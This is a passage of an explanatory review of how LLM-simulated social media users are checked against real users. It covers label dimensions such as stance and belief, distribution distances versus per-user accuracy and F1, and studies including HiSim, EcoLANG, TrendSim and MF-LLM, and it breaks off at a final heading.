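# Measuring whether simulated social media users behave like real ones: stance, belief, subjectivity and intent

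## What is compared when a simulated user is tested against a real one

A social simulation is a computer model of a group of people who influence one another. In the older kind, called an agent-based model, a programmer writes a rule for each person, such as a formula that moves their opinion slightly towards their friends' opinions. Many researchers now replace these rules with a large language model (LLM). They give the LLM a description of a person and of what that person can see, and the LLM writes what the person might do next. The method suits social media well because most of what people do there is text.

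*From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes simulations of individuals, small groups with a task, and whole societies. It describes the typical agent as having four parts: a profile (who the person is), a memory (what has happened so far), planning, and a set of possible actions. A simulated user is an agent of this kind, a language model that a researcher has prompted or trained to produce one social media user's actions. An action is one observable act, such as a comment, a repost or a survey answer.

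*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulates users whose age, gender and level of education are drawn from real demographic distributions. They browse a feed of real posts from Twitter/X and like, comment, repost or follow. None of them represents a particular real person, so the study checks whether an intervention has the same effect in the simulation as in a field experiment with humans. A more direct test is possible when each simulated user has a real counterpart whose action is on record. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) argues for this kind of test because LLM agents are increasingly used while methods for checking them remain limited, and because a comment can sound plausible without resembling anything the user would have written.

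### The record and the pipeline

*MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes its real data from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. The corpus covers about 5,000 events in seven fields, including politics, health and sport. For each event, it contains a topic, the responses of 100 to 1,000 users in chronological order, and a profile of each user that includes location, gender, follower count and activity level. It leaves out people who read about the event but did not respond. Twitter data have a similar gap. *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) lets simulated users post, retweet, reply, like or do nothing, but it could score only the choice between posting and retweeting because its data showed no other behaviour.

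In the usual pipeline, the simulator receives the topic, a short description of the user and some account of what others have written so far, and generates an action. A second language model, the annotator (GPT-4o-mini for Mi and colleagues), labels both the real action and the generated one. A script counts the labels, and the researchers then compare the simulated counts with the real ones, or compare the two labels user by user. They use labels because two comments can do the same thing without sharing any words. The comparison therefore leaves out anything the labels don't cover, including wit and phrasing.

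Each label belongs to a dimension, one aspect of the action, and the values it can take are the classes of that dimension. Mi and colleagues use eight dimensions, among them stance, belief, subjectivity and intent. One of their events shows how these work. A rumour on Weibo blamed the withdrawal of the hurdler Liu Xiang from the London Olympics on organisers who had set the hurdles too far apart. One real user responded: "Is it true? Or fake? Too many rumors going around." In the same row of their comparison stands a simulated comment: "Fake people and fake stories are all rumors, don't believe them!" Applying their definitions by hand gives roughly these labels:

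| Dimension | What the label records | Classes | Real comment | Simulated comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | position towards the topic | support, neutral, oppose | neutral | oppose |
| Belief | whether the comment treats the claim as true | believe, doubt | doubt | doubt |
| Subjectivity | personal opinion or statement of fact | subjective, objective | subjective | subjective |
| Intent | purpose of the comment | question, promotion, opinion | question | opinion |

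The pair agrees on belief and subjectivity but disagrees on stance and intent, so there is no single answer to whether the simulator got this user right. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The annotator model is told to look for implied opposition, and a strict reader could label the real comment "oppose", in which case the pair would agree on stance too. Belief also doesn't follow from stance. A user who was sure that the hurdles had moved, and furious about it, would believe the claim but oppose the change.

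### Totals, spread and person

Suppose that of 100 real users, 20 support a proposal, 30 are neutral and 50 oppose it. Population fit is how closely a simulator's totals for each stance match these numbers.

Spread needs its own comparison, because researchers often reduce the totals to an average, which can hide differences in spread. If support is scored as +1, neutral as 0 and oppose as −1, the 100 real users average −0.3. A simulated population with 70 neutral users and 30 opponents has the same average, but it contains no supporters, and its standard deviation is 0.46 rather than 0.78. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this lack of variety as the typical failure of language models, which tend to act as an "average persona". In a number-choosing game, for example, GPT-4 reproduced the favourite human choices of 33, 50 and 66 but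 picked the numbers in between far less often than people do. Of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, most compared their output with real data, but fewer than half examined variance, and most of those found less of it than in humans. The same uniformity is visible in the text GPT-4o-mini produced for the Liu Xiang event, in which user after user with different profiles found the news "really heartbreaking".

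A single person's possible responses also vary. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) describes a recorded comment as only one draw from the responses that person might have given.

Individual accuracy is the share of users whose simulated version falls into the same class as they do. Two hypothetical simulators of 100 users show how much it can differ from accuracy on the class totals. Simulator A turns all 20 supporters and all 30 neutral users into opponents, and turns the 50 real opponents into 20 supporters and 30 neutral users. Its totals are exactly right, but it misclassifies every user. Simulator B outputs "oppose" for everyone, which makes its totals badly off but classifies 50 users correctly.

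### Distances between two sets of totals

Write P(c) for the share of real users in class c and Q(c) for the share of simulated users. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, collect the standard ways of measuring how far apart two such distributions lie. The simplest is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

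Total variation runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 for Simulator A and ½ (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.5 for Simulator B, so half of Simulator B's users would have to change class for the totals to match. The measure does not depend on which users are in which class or on how far apart two classes are, so a supporter who becomes an opponent counts the same as one who becomes neutral.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build their benchmark score on this distance. They pool individual survey and experiment answers into group distributions and ask how much closer a model's prediction comes to the human distribution than a uniform guess U does:

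S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

A perfect match scores 100 and the uniform guess scores 0. In practice, the denominator is averaged over a whole dataset, because it would be zero for a question on which humans split evenly. For the 100 users, TV(P, U) is 1/6, so Simulator A would score 100 and Simulator B −200. The best of the 45 models in the 2025 benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Because the answers are pooled, the score tests only population fit, and a model with A's defect would look flawless.

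Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts another:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(c) log (P(c) / Q(c))

KL divergence depends on direction. From real to simulated users, it is infinite if simulated users never occupy a class that real users do, and Simulator B leaves two such classes empty. From simulated to real users, it is log 2 for Simulator B, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Like total variation, KL divergence does not depend on which user is in which class or on the order of the classes.

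To get a finite KL divergence for Simulator B, a program has to replace the zeros with a small number, and the choice of number largely determines the result. With natural logarithms, replacing each zero share with 0.001 gives a divergence of about 2.4, using one in a million gives 5.9, and using one in ten billion gives 10.5. KL figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both state how they treated empty classes.

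Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their midpoint M = ½ (P + Q). In the form that *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) gives:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric. *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances* (2021) notes that it never exceeds log 2, or 1 bit, and that its square root is a true metric. Simulator B scores 0.31 bits. This measure too ignores who did what and the order of the classes. Another drawback is that it penalises the loss of a class only mildly. A class that the simulator never produces adds only half its real share, so losing a 2 per cent minority adds 0.01 bits.

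Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the classes are. One can picture it as the least effort needed to reshape one pile of earth into another, where effort is the amount moved times the distance. For ordered classes one step apart, with F the running total of the shares:

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

Matching Simulator B to the real users means moving 0.2 of the population two steps, from oppose to support, and 0.3 one step, from oppose to neutral, for a Wasserstein distance of 0.7. This distance still does not depend on which user did what, and someone has to choose the distances between classes. That is easy enough for stance, but intent has no natural order, since a question is no nearer to an opinion than to a promotion. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) points out that when all classes are equally far apart, the Wasserstein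 distance is total variation again.

### Scores that keep each user with their own label

Accuracy and the F1 scores start from a different table, which crosses each user's real class with that same user's simulated class. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, sets out the formulas. With correct(c) for the number of users whom the simulator rightly puts in class c, and N for the number of users:

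accuracy = Σ correct(c) / N

Accuracy doesn't depend on which classes the errors fall in, so a simulator can miss every member of a small class and lose almost no accuracy. Many papers also report micro F1, which pools all classes before calculating the score. Opitz shows that micro F1 equals accuracy when every action has exactly one class, so it has the same weakness.

Macro F1 first calculates a score for each class and then takes the plain average over the n classes:

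F1(c) = 2 × correct(c) / (simulated(c) + real(c))
macro F1 = Σ F1(c) / n

Here simulated(c) and real(c) are the numbers of simulated and real users in the class. Simulator B gets 2 × 50 / (100 + 50) = 0.67 for "oppose" and 0 for the two others, hence a macro F1 of 0.22. A class of three people now weighs as much as a class of ninety. Within each class, though, the score does not distinguish users whom the simulator wrongly put in from users whom it wrongly left out. Opitz also warns that a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them, goes by the same name and can differ from the first by as much as 0.5. (For Simulator B the two happen to agree.)

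Accuracy can be much higher than macro F1 in real data. When Mou and colleagues compared the stances of simulated and real Twitter users during the #MeToo movement, accuracy was 0.97 but F1 was only 0.34, because almost all stances were supportive or neutral and the model had trouble producing anything but support.

Set side by side, the scores of the two artificial simulators look like this:

| Score | Best value | Simulator A | Simulator B |
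|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| KL, real to simulated | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Wasserstein | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy and micro F1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Macro F1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |

Simulator A does better on every distance, while Simulator B does better on every score based on pairs. The two kinds of measure are still related. Gibbs and Su give a second definition of total variation (TV) as the smallest share of mismatched pairs that any pairing of the two distributions can achieve, so accuracy cannot exceed 1 − TV. Simulator B has a TV of 0.5 and reaches the resulting limit of 50 per cent accuracy. Simulator A's TV of 0 would allow 100 per cent accuracy, but its actual accuracy is 0 per cent.

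So a simulator that gets the totals wrong must be wrong about some individuals, but getting the totals right proves almost nothing about individuals unless the population is lopsided. If 90 of 100 users oppose a proposal in reality and 90 also do so in the simulation, the two must match for at least 80 users. High accuracy on an event where nearly everyone agreed is therefore weak evidence that the simulator captures anything about individual users.

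Whether this matters depends on the use. Wu and colleagues argue that collective patterns often survive crude models of the individual, and that the priority is enough diversity among the agents. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which very simple rules produce divided neighbourhoods. Simulator A is also good enough for somebody who wants only a count of opponents. But its totals are right only because its errors cancel, and they cancel only for this mix of people. Suppose the 30 neutral users leave the platform and A treats everyone else as before. The real population is now 20 supporters and 50 opponents, while A produces 20 supporters, 30 neutral users and 20 opponents. Total variation rises from 0 to 0.43, although nobody has changed their mind. The usual reason for simulating is to learn what would happen under different conditions, and anyone doing that has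 reason to care whether individual users are simulated correctly, even if they are interested only in the totals.

### One step at a time, or a whole run

All these scores also depend on what the simulated user was shown. In a single-step test, which machine-learning researchers call teacher forcing, the researcher supplies the real history up to some point and asks only for the next action. To test the sixtieth user in the Liu Xiang thread, the researcher would show the model the first 59 real comments, score its answer, and then test the next user with 60 real comments. In a rollout, the simulated answer stays in the thread, and later simulated users react to it.

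Mou and colleagues score both individual stance, content and behaviour in single rounds with authentic context, and the distribution of attitudes in continuous runs of 14 steps. *PolicySim* (2026) likewise separates the realism of individual decisions from how the distribution of stances changes over time. Mi and colleagues begin with a warm-up on real comments and then let the simulation run by itself, with a second language model keeping a running summary of what the population has said. Their label-by-label results come from simulating the 50th to 300th users in each event.

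A high single-step score does not guarantee a good rollout. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark that uses sequences of symbols and no people, gives the arithmetic. Let ε₁ be the chance of an error at the first step, ε₂ the chance of an error at the second step if the first was right, and so on. The chance of getting k steps right in a row is then

(1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − ε_k)

With a constant 5 per cent chance of error at each step, the chance of a run with no errors is 36 per cent after 20 steps and 0.6 per cent after 100. A social simulation doesn't need to reproduce a thread comment for comment, and many individual errors will cancel in the totals. The dangerous errors are those that change what later users read. If the first simulated comments are a little too angry, the next users join an angrier thread than the real one and may well reply angrily too. Mi and colleagues observed such drift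 in their own long runs, and *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026) found that MF-LLM and the other existing methods it tested all got worse when the rollout went past its default length.

Testing a model both on predicting the next action from the true history and in free runs helps locate the source of its errors. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) used both tests on models that had to follow a player's rule through a sequence of interactions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner predicted the next action well from the true history, so their errors in free runs came at least partly from difficulty following the rule over a longer stretch. A model that predicts poorly even from the true history has a more basic problem, which correcting drift will not fix.

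Individual accuracy is hard to interpret late in a rollout. By the two-hundredth comment, the simulated user is answering a thread that the real user never saw, so a mismatch may be a reasonable response to a different conversation. This is a good reason to test individual users in single steps with real context, and totals in rollouts with simulated context, as Mou and colleagues do. A simulator can still pass both tests when the wrong users produce the right totals within the rollout.

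## HiSim and its successors: matching stance and belief reply by reply

Testing individuals one step at a time and populations over a whole run goes back to HiSim, which Mou and colleagues built in 2024 to simulate Twitter during social movements. They wanted to predict how 1,000 users' opinions would shift after a piece of news. Running a language model for every user would have cost too much, so GPT-3.5 Turbo played only 300 influential or very active users, and a formula updated the opinions of the other 700.

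Every user has an attitude score between −1 (full opposition) and +1 (full support). For text, GPT-3.5 supplied the sign of the score by labelling the stance, and a sentiment tool called TextBlob supplied the size. The researchers tried five formulas for the 700 ordinary users. In one of the simplest, the bounded confidence model, user i reads a message from user j and moves by

Δa_i = α (a_j − a_i) if |a_j − a_i| < ε, and otherwise by 0

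Users therefore move towards opinions near their own and disregard the rest. With the values chosen for #MeToo, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a user at 0.2 who reads a message from someone at 0.4 moves to 0.22, while a message from someone at 0.6 has no effect.

### Three labels for each reply

For the individual test, Mou and colleagues used the 300 core users' tweets from three movements: #MeToo, the overturning of Roe v. Wade, and Black Lives Matter (BLM). They gave the model the user's profile, earlier opinions, the news and the tweets visible at the time, and asked it for one action. GPT-3.5 labelled the real and simulated text for stance (support, neutral or oppose, classes that MF-LLM later reused) and for content type (call for action, sharing of opinion, reference to a third party, testimony, or other). Mou and colleagues also compared whether the real and simulated users wrote a new post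 or retweeted.

Stance accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.97, and Mou and colleagues concluded that the model captures the stances of core users effectively. They did not report a score for a trivial simulator, but it can be calculated from the class counts in their appendix. Of the 2,214 sampled #MeToo tweets, 2,166 are supportive, 33 neutral and 15 opposed, so a program that always answered "support" would be right 97.8 per cent of the time. The table makes the same comparison for every dimension, treating all the reported F1 scores as macro averages.

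| Dimension | Movement | HiSim accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commonest class | HiSim F1 | F1 of always giving the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | #MeToo | 0.968 | 0.978 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Stance | Roe | 0.943 | 0.981 | 0.336 | 0.330 |
| Stance | BLM | 0.899 | 0.962 | 0.374 | 0.327 |
| Content type | #MeToo | 0.701 | 0.809 | 0.199 | 0.179 |
| Content type | Roe | 0.642 | 0.935 | 0.196 | 0.193 |
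| Content type | BLM | 0.735 | 0.913 | 0.222 | 0.191 |
| Post or retweet | #MeToo | 0.731 | 0.809 | 0.521 | 0.447 |
| Post or retweet | Roe | 0.667 | 0.935 | 0.469 | 0.483 |
| Post or retweet | BLM | 0.780 | 0.913 | 0.576 | 0.477 |

The constant answer has higher accuracy than HiSim in all nine rows. HiSim has the higher F1 in eight, but its lead on stance is 0.01 for #MeToo, less than 0.01 for Roe and about 0.05 for BLM. This is weak evidence that the model could tell which users were neutral or opposed. Mou and colleagues attribute the low F1 scores to language models' tendency to take a clear position, whereas real users often just share a link or mention somebody.

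The counts also suggest that two of the three dimensions overlap. In each movement, the number of tweets labelled "reference to a third party" equals the number of retweets (1,792, 3,362 and 887). The researchers seem to have counted every retweet as such a reference. If so, a simulated user who writes a post where the real one retweeted will usually fail to match on both dimensions, and agreement on both is barely more informative than agreement on one.

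The annotator model's labels are fairly reliable. A manual check found that 93 per cent of its stance labels and 92 per cent of its content-type labels were correct. The researchers had already removed tweets of fewer than ten words and bare reposts of news articles, which are hard to label. But an annotator that gets about 7 stance labels in 100 wrong is poorly suited to a #MeToo sample in which only about 2 tweets in 100 are not supportive.

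Because nearly all the labels fell into "support" and "neutral", Mou and colleagues added a measure that uses the attitude scores directly, the mean absolute error (MAE):

MAE = (1/N) Σ |simulated attitude of user i − real attitude of user i|

If a real user scores 0.9 and the simulated one scores 0.3, both count as supporters, so their stance labels match even though the error is 0.6. The MAE was 0.23 for #MeToo, 0.21 for Roe and 0.16 for BLM, the reverse of their ranking by accuracy. The model misclassified more users on BLM than on #MeToo, but its BLM scores were closer to the real ones on average. Whether 0.16 is good depends on how much the real users differ from one another. If most of them have nearly the same score, giving everybody that score would do as well, and the study has no such baseline.

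### What the mean and the standard deviation miss

In the 14-step rollout that serves as the population test, Mou and colleagues summarise the attitudes at each step with two numbers:

bias = mean attitude − 0
diversity = √( (1/N) Σ (a_i − mean attitude)² )

Bias here is the average user's distance from neutral, and diversity is the standard deviation. For both, the study reports the gap between simulated and real values, averaged over the steps. The formula named after the modeller Jan Lorenz performed best for ordinary users on Roe. On a scale two units wide, its bias error was only 0.002 to 0.009 across the three movements, and its diversity error only 0.008 to 0.015.

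Two very different populations can have the same bias and diversity. Suppose one has 800 users, with 400 at −0.5 and 400 at +0.5. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.5. Suppose another also has 800 users, with 600 at 0, 100 at −1 and 100 at +1. The mean is again 0, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 1²) = 0.5. The first population is split into two moderate camps with nobody in between, while the second has a large indifferent majority and two small extreme fringes. If one were a simulation of the other, bias error and diversity error would both be 0, but total variation over the three stance classes would be 0.75, because three quarters of the users would have to change class. Like the distances between totals, bias and diversity don't show who holds which view.

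These measures also don't show whether opinion moved in the right direction, so the study compares the average attitude over time using correlation and dynamic time warping, which allows for one curve running ahead of the other. On Roe, a simulation in which the bounded confidence formula governed all 1,000 users had a bias error of 0.027 and a diversity error of 0.014. But its correlation was −0.78, meaning the simulated average tended to fall when the real one rose. The hybrid with Lorenz's formula reached a correlation of +0.76 with nearly the same diversity error, 0.015.

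The language model's temperature had a similar effect. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 1, which makes the model's word choices more random, the #MeToo correlation of one hybrid fell from 0.70 to 0.44, but its bias and diversity errors grew by less than 0.005.

The errors may be small partly because each simulated user starts with an attitude taken from the real user's own tweets in the same period, and each event lasts about a week. If few people changed their minds in that week, a simulation in which attitudes never change would also have small errors. Mou and colleagues compare their hybrids with formula-only simulations but not with a no-change simulation. They chose the formulas' parameters that gave the lowest bias and diversity errors on one event, then tested them on another. The second event fairly tests whether the fit carries over, but the tuning did not favour parameters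 that get the trend right.

Later work such as *PolicySim* still uses the two-level design. In *PolicySim*, larger Qwen models did better on most individual-level measures, but there were exceptions, including accuracy in choosing the right behaviour.

### Stance and belief in rumour threads

Simulated users write longer replies than people do, and each long reply adds to the computation needed for the replies that follow, because later users have to read it. In *EcoLANG*, Mou, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this computation by shrinking the model's vocabulary and adding a short instruction to be brief. They found the instruction through an evolutionary search, testing candidates in simulated conversations and generating new ones from the best. To show that brevity did not make the simulation less realistic, they tested it partly on PHEME, a collection of Twitter threads about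 rumours and true stories.

They used 196 threads with 2 to 31 users each, and simulated the users with Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled the stance of each user's first reply towards the source tweet as support, deny, query (asking for evidence) or comment (a remark that doesn't help settle whether the story is true). Stance here concerns the truth of the story, so it is closer to belief than HiSim's stance towards a movement.

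The belief label comes from the end of the simulation, which makes a mismatch harder to interpret than one on the first reply. The label can be belief, disbelief or "unknown", which the researchers added after seeing that some people never reveal what they think. The annotator is told to count doubts and requests for evidence as disbelief. Someone who writes only "Source?" is therefore labelled as a "query" for stance and as disbelief for belief, even if they would have accepted the story after seeing a link.

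Mou and colleagues report the percentage of users whose labels match and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the real and simulated belief distributions. They also gave the evolved instruction to two other small models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, and tried KQML, a formal language from the 1990s for messages between software agents.

| Simulated users | Stance match (%) | Belief match (%) | JS divergence of beliefs |
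|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary language | 66.2 | 42.4 | 0.137 |
| Llama, EcoLANG | 66.3 | 45.5 | 0.128 |
| Llama, KQML | 57.7 | 42.1 | 0.130 |
| Qwen, ordinary language | 63.4 | 49.3 | 0.143 |
| Qwen, brief instruction | 63.0 | 51.7 | 0.148 |
| Mistral, ordinary language | 63.0 | 52.4 | 0.153 |
| Mistral, brief instruction | 63.8 | 60.0 | 0.148 |

EcoLANG met its own goal, since it shortened replies by a fifth without lowering any of these scores. Every Llama version comes closer to the real distribution of beliefs than any version of Qwen or Mistral, yet matches fewer individual users. Mistral with the brief instruction gets 60 per cent of the beliefs right, compared with 45.5 per cent for Llama with EcoLANG, but its distribution diverges more from the real one. The same instruction improved Qwen's belief match but worsened its divergence. Somebody choosing a model would therefore pick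 Llama for population fit but Mistral for individual accuracy.

The belief scores come with a large measurement error. On 100 simulated cases, GPT-4o-mini, the annotator, agreed with humans on 94 per cent of stance labels but only 78 per cent of belief labels. If its mistakes on real and simulated replies are independent, both belief labels are correct in 0.78 × 0.78 = 61 per cent of cases, and at most another 5 per cent match because it made the same mistake twice. A perfect simulator would then score between 61 and 66 per cent. The annotator probably makes similar mistakes on similar replies, which would raise this ceiling, but Mistral's 60 per cent may still be nearer to the best attainable score than it looks. The equivalent ceiling for stance is about 88 per cent, so the models' stance scores in the sixties leave considerable room for improvement.

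In *EcoLANG*, Mou and colleagues also reran HiSim's #MeToo and Roe events. Llama's first replies matched the real stance in 70 per cent of cases and the real content type in about 30 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with HiSim's because the software, the model, the annotator and the sampling of replies all differ.

A side experiment on the same events used AgentTorch, which sorts the 1,000 users by gender, political leaning and activity, simulates only 36 typical users, and copies their answers to everyone else. With ordinary language, stance match fell only from 70.3 to 67.9 per cent, content match rose from 30.2 to 31.8 per cent, and the diversity error improved slightly, from 0.027 to 0.024. Similarity to the wording of the real tweets fell more, from 0.78 to 0.67. If stance match depended on knowing individual users, it should have fallen much further. Most of what the models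 got right on these events was apparently common to broad groups of users.

### More accurate users, nearly the same spread

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Introvert*, applied HiSim's measures to Reddit. They collected data on three events, each with about 1,400 to 2,000 users, and added emotion to the labels. Their basic simulated users had an average F1 of 0.626 on stance, 0.721 on content type and 0.613 on emotion. The stance score may not be comparable with HiSim's much lower 0.34, because the paper gives neither the class counts nor the kind of F1, and a more even split of opinion would by itself raise a macro F1. At the end of the run, the simulated users leaned too far in one direction (a bias error of 0.108) and differed too little from one another (a diversity error of 0.087).

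The researchers suspected that the model was skipping steps that people go through when they react to others. They gave the simulated users a memory for social experience and had them first interpret the situation, then set a goal, then weigh possible responses. This raised the F1 scores to 0.745 for stance, 0.888 for content type and 0.697 for emotion. The bias error halved, to 0.052, but the diversity error, which measures the mismatch in spread, fell only slightly, to 0.082. By the paper's own definition, a lower bias error means an average closer to the real one, though Zhang and colleagues read it as an average closer to neutral. The basic users ran for seven steps and the improved ones for eleven, so the comparison is loose.

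A questionnaire in the same study suggests a possible cause. The researchers asked 200 people and 200 simulated users 13 questions about situations such as discovering that a close friend had left them out of a party. When asked whether they would need more information before judging the friend, people used the whole five-point scale, while the simulated users mostly answered near the middle. Most correlations between the simulated users' answers to different questions were above 0.6, and a simulated user who wanted to dominate was nearly always aggressive as well. Among people, the correlations were weaker and limited to related feelings, such as anger and aggression. The simulated users varied roughly along a single scale from mild to hostile, which left them fewer ways to differ from one another.

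### Whether a user replies at all

The studies so far score only what people said. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, also tested the decision to say something. They collected English and German political posts on X by members of the national parliaments, along with replies by ordinary users, and kept only the most active accounts. They excluded retweets, which make up most of HiSim's sample.

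For the text, they compared a small Llama model given only examples in its prompt with a version they had fine-tuned (trained further) on real posts and replies. One of their scores is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences the generated text shares with the real text. They also ran classifiers for sentiment, emotion, offensiveness and similar traits on both texts and correlated the results.

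| Task | BLEU, prompted | BLEU, fine-tuned | Sentiment correlation, prompted | Sentiment correlation, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 | 0.085 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| English replies | 0.019 | 0.239 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| German posts | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| German replies | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Fine-tuning helped everywhere, but much more in English. Part of the German shortfall may come from the measurement, because the researchers had to use classifiers trained on English. The correlation compares each simulated reply with its real counterpart, but it doesn't change if every simulated reply is more cheerful than the real one by a fixed amount, so it can be perfect even when the overall mood of the simulated platform is wrong.

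The English BLEU score of 0.239 may also be partly due to the model having seen the same users in training. Münker and colleagues tested on samples that the model had not seen, but they do not mention keeping the users separate. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, the same three researchers and a colleague fine-tuned larger models on 3,800 users per language and tested them on 650 others, showing the model up to 29 earlier replies by each test user. English BLEU reached only 0.083. The samples also differ, so the gap has more than one possible explanation.

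BLEU also misses agreement in meaning. In an example from that follow-up, someone complains about a meeting that could have been an email, and the real user answers "Story of my life". Before fine-tuning, the model replied "That is annoying", which shares no words with the real answer but takes the same side. After fine-tuning, the model told the writer to be grateful for having a job.

Münker and colleagues trained a separate classifier on a user's past interactions to predict whether that user would reply to a given post. Its F1 was 0.972 in English and 0.703 in German. The English figure is the highest individual-level score in any of these studies, but it comes from a test set of 500 posts the user answered and 500 the user did not, whereas people on a real feed leave nearly every post unanswered. The researchers also had to assume that a missing reply was a decision not to reply, although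 some users may never have seen the post.

Suppose a user sees 10,000 posts and replies to 100 of them. The English classifier correctly predicts 97.4 per cent of the real replies, or about 97, but also predicts replies to 2.8 per cent of the 9,900 ignored posts, or about 277. The simulated user would therefore write 374 replies instead of 100, and the real user never wrote about three quarters of them. With the German classifier's error rates, the total would be about 3,700. A classifier can thus be nearly perfect on a balanced test and still produce several times too many replies when used unadjusted in a simulation. Raising the threshold for predicting a reply would reduce the excess but miss more of the real replies.

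### Ratings without a real user

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review of the field, distinguishes studies that compare simulated content with real data, as HiSim does, from studies that rate how human a conversation seems. Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2024) used such a rating in *TrendSim*. Their simulator models how malicious comments affect users who discuss a trending topic. It uses 1,000 user profiles that a language model summarised from real posts on a Chinese platform.

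Zhang and colleagues evaluated TrendSim's simulated users by showing three language models each user's profile, mood score, topic and action. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how consistent the action was with the character, which the researchers rescaled to a score from 0 to 1. TrendSim scored 0.915 on average. A human volunteer who played the same roles scored 0.904, and GLM-4, a general-purpose language model with a simple prompt, scored 0.916. The researchers took these scores as a sign that TrendSim can simulate users well and that people may not be good at playing others.

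The ratings of TrendSim and the volunteer differed by 0.011, while the standard deviation of the ratings was about 0.07. The human behaviour came from only one undergraduate. Plain GLM-4 did as well as TrendSim, so the rating is not evidence that the simulator's memory and perception modules make its behaviour more realistic.

More seriously, the raters never saw what the real users did. They judged whether an action suited a short description, and a language model working from that description can match it more closely than a real person would. A user described as cheerful and fond of sport may act out of character and post something bitter about a match, and a rater would mark that down even though it really happened. A simulator could therefore score higher than the people it simulates by being more predictable. The profiles came from real posts, so the researchers could have held back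 a few posts per user and had the same models rate them to find out what score real users get.

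## MF-LLM's eight labels for a comment, and the model that assigns them

In MF-LLM, Mi and colleagues use an annotator that labels real and simulated comments under the same instructions, whereas TrendSim's raters never saw what real users did. "MF" stands for mean field, an approach that replaces the many influences between individuals with one average influence. Here that average is a running summary of the crowd, about 200 words long, which a language model rewrites after each batch of comments. Every simulated user reads the summary along with the topic and a two-sentence profile.

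The profile gives the user's location, gender, self-description and verification status. It sorts counts such as the number of friends into bands, so anyone with 31 to 1,000 friends has a "moderate" number. It contains nothing the user wrote about earlier events. The simulator therefore cannot distinguish two users with matching profiles, which limits how well it can predict either of them.

### Eight dimensions and their default rules

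The annotator receives the topic and a numbered list of comments, without the profiles or the thread. For each comment, it returns a class on each of eight dimensions and some keywords that aren't used in the scores. The table shows how the dimensions apply to two real responses to the Liu Xiang rumour: a plain repost and the question "Is it real or fake?"

| Dimension | What the label records | Classes | Plain repost | "Is it real or fake?" |
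|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour | whether the comment passes on or challenges the story | spread, counter | spread | counter |
| Sentiment | emotion | angry, calm, happy, sad, fear, surprise | calm | calm |
| Attitude | overall emotional tone | positive, negative, neutral | neutral | neutral |
| Behaviour | type of act | share, comment | share | comment |
| Stance | position towards the topic | support, oppose, neutral | neutral | neutral |
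| Belief | whether the comment treats the topic as true | believe, doubt | believe | doubt |
| Subjectivity | personal opinion or statement of fact | subjective, objective | objective | subjective |
| Intent | purpose | question, promotion, opinion | promotion | question |

Explicit rules determine the repost's labels for rumour, sentiment, behaviour and belief. The other four follow a sample answer in the prompt, which evidently describes a repost, since its keywords are "share" and "weibo". The question's labels were assigned by hand, and two of them are debatable. The first is sentiment, where "surprise" would fit about as well as "calm". The paper's main text also mentions "doubtful" as a sentiment, but the annotator cannot choose it. The second is the choice between opinion and statement of fact, because the annotator has to pick one and a question is neither.

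The "spread" label covers every comment that doesn't challenge the story, including one that only tags a friend or vents an emotion. This makes some sense for a rumour, but the same instructions apply to every topic. One event that Mi and colleagues follow closely is a debate about delaying retirement. A user who angrily rejects the proposal is labelled as spreading a rumour, because they don't dispute that the proposal exists. Nearly everyone is labelled "spread" on such a topic, so a simulator can easily match the rumour totals.

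The definitions also link the dimensions. "Counter" and "doubt" both cover comments that question or refute the topic. An angry, sad or frightened comment will usually have a negative attitude, and a share will usually have promotion as its intent. Most of the 2,592 possible combinations of classes would be rare or absurd. The prompt's sample answer may strengthen these links. Its only two comments, the repost and an angry denial, differ on all eight dimensions, so an annotator that imitates the sample could start assigning labels in fixed sets.

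### How much a correct repost rate can earn

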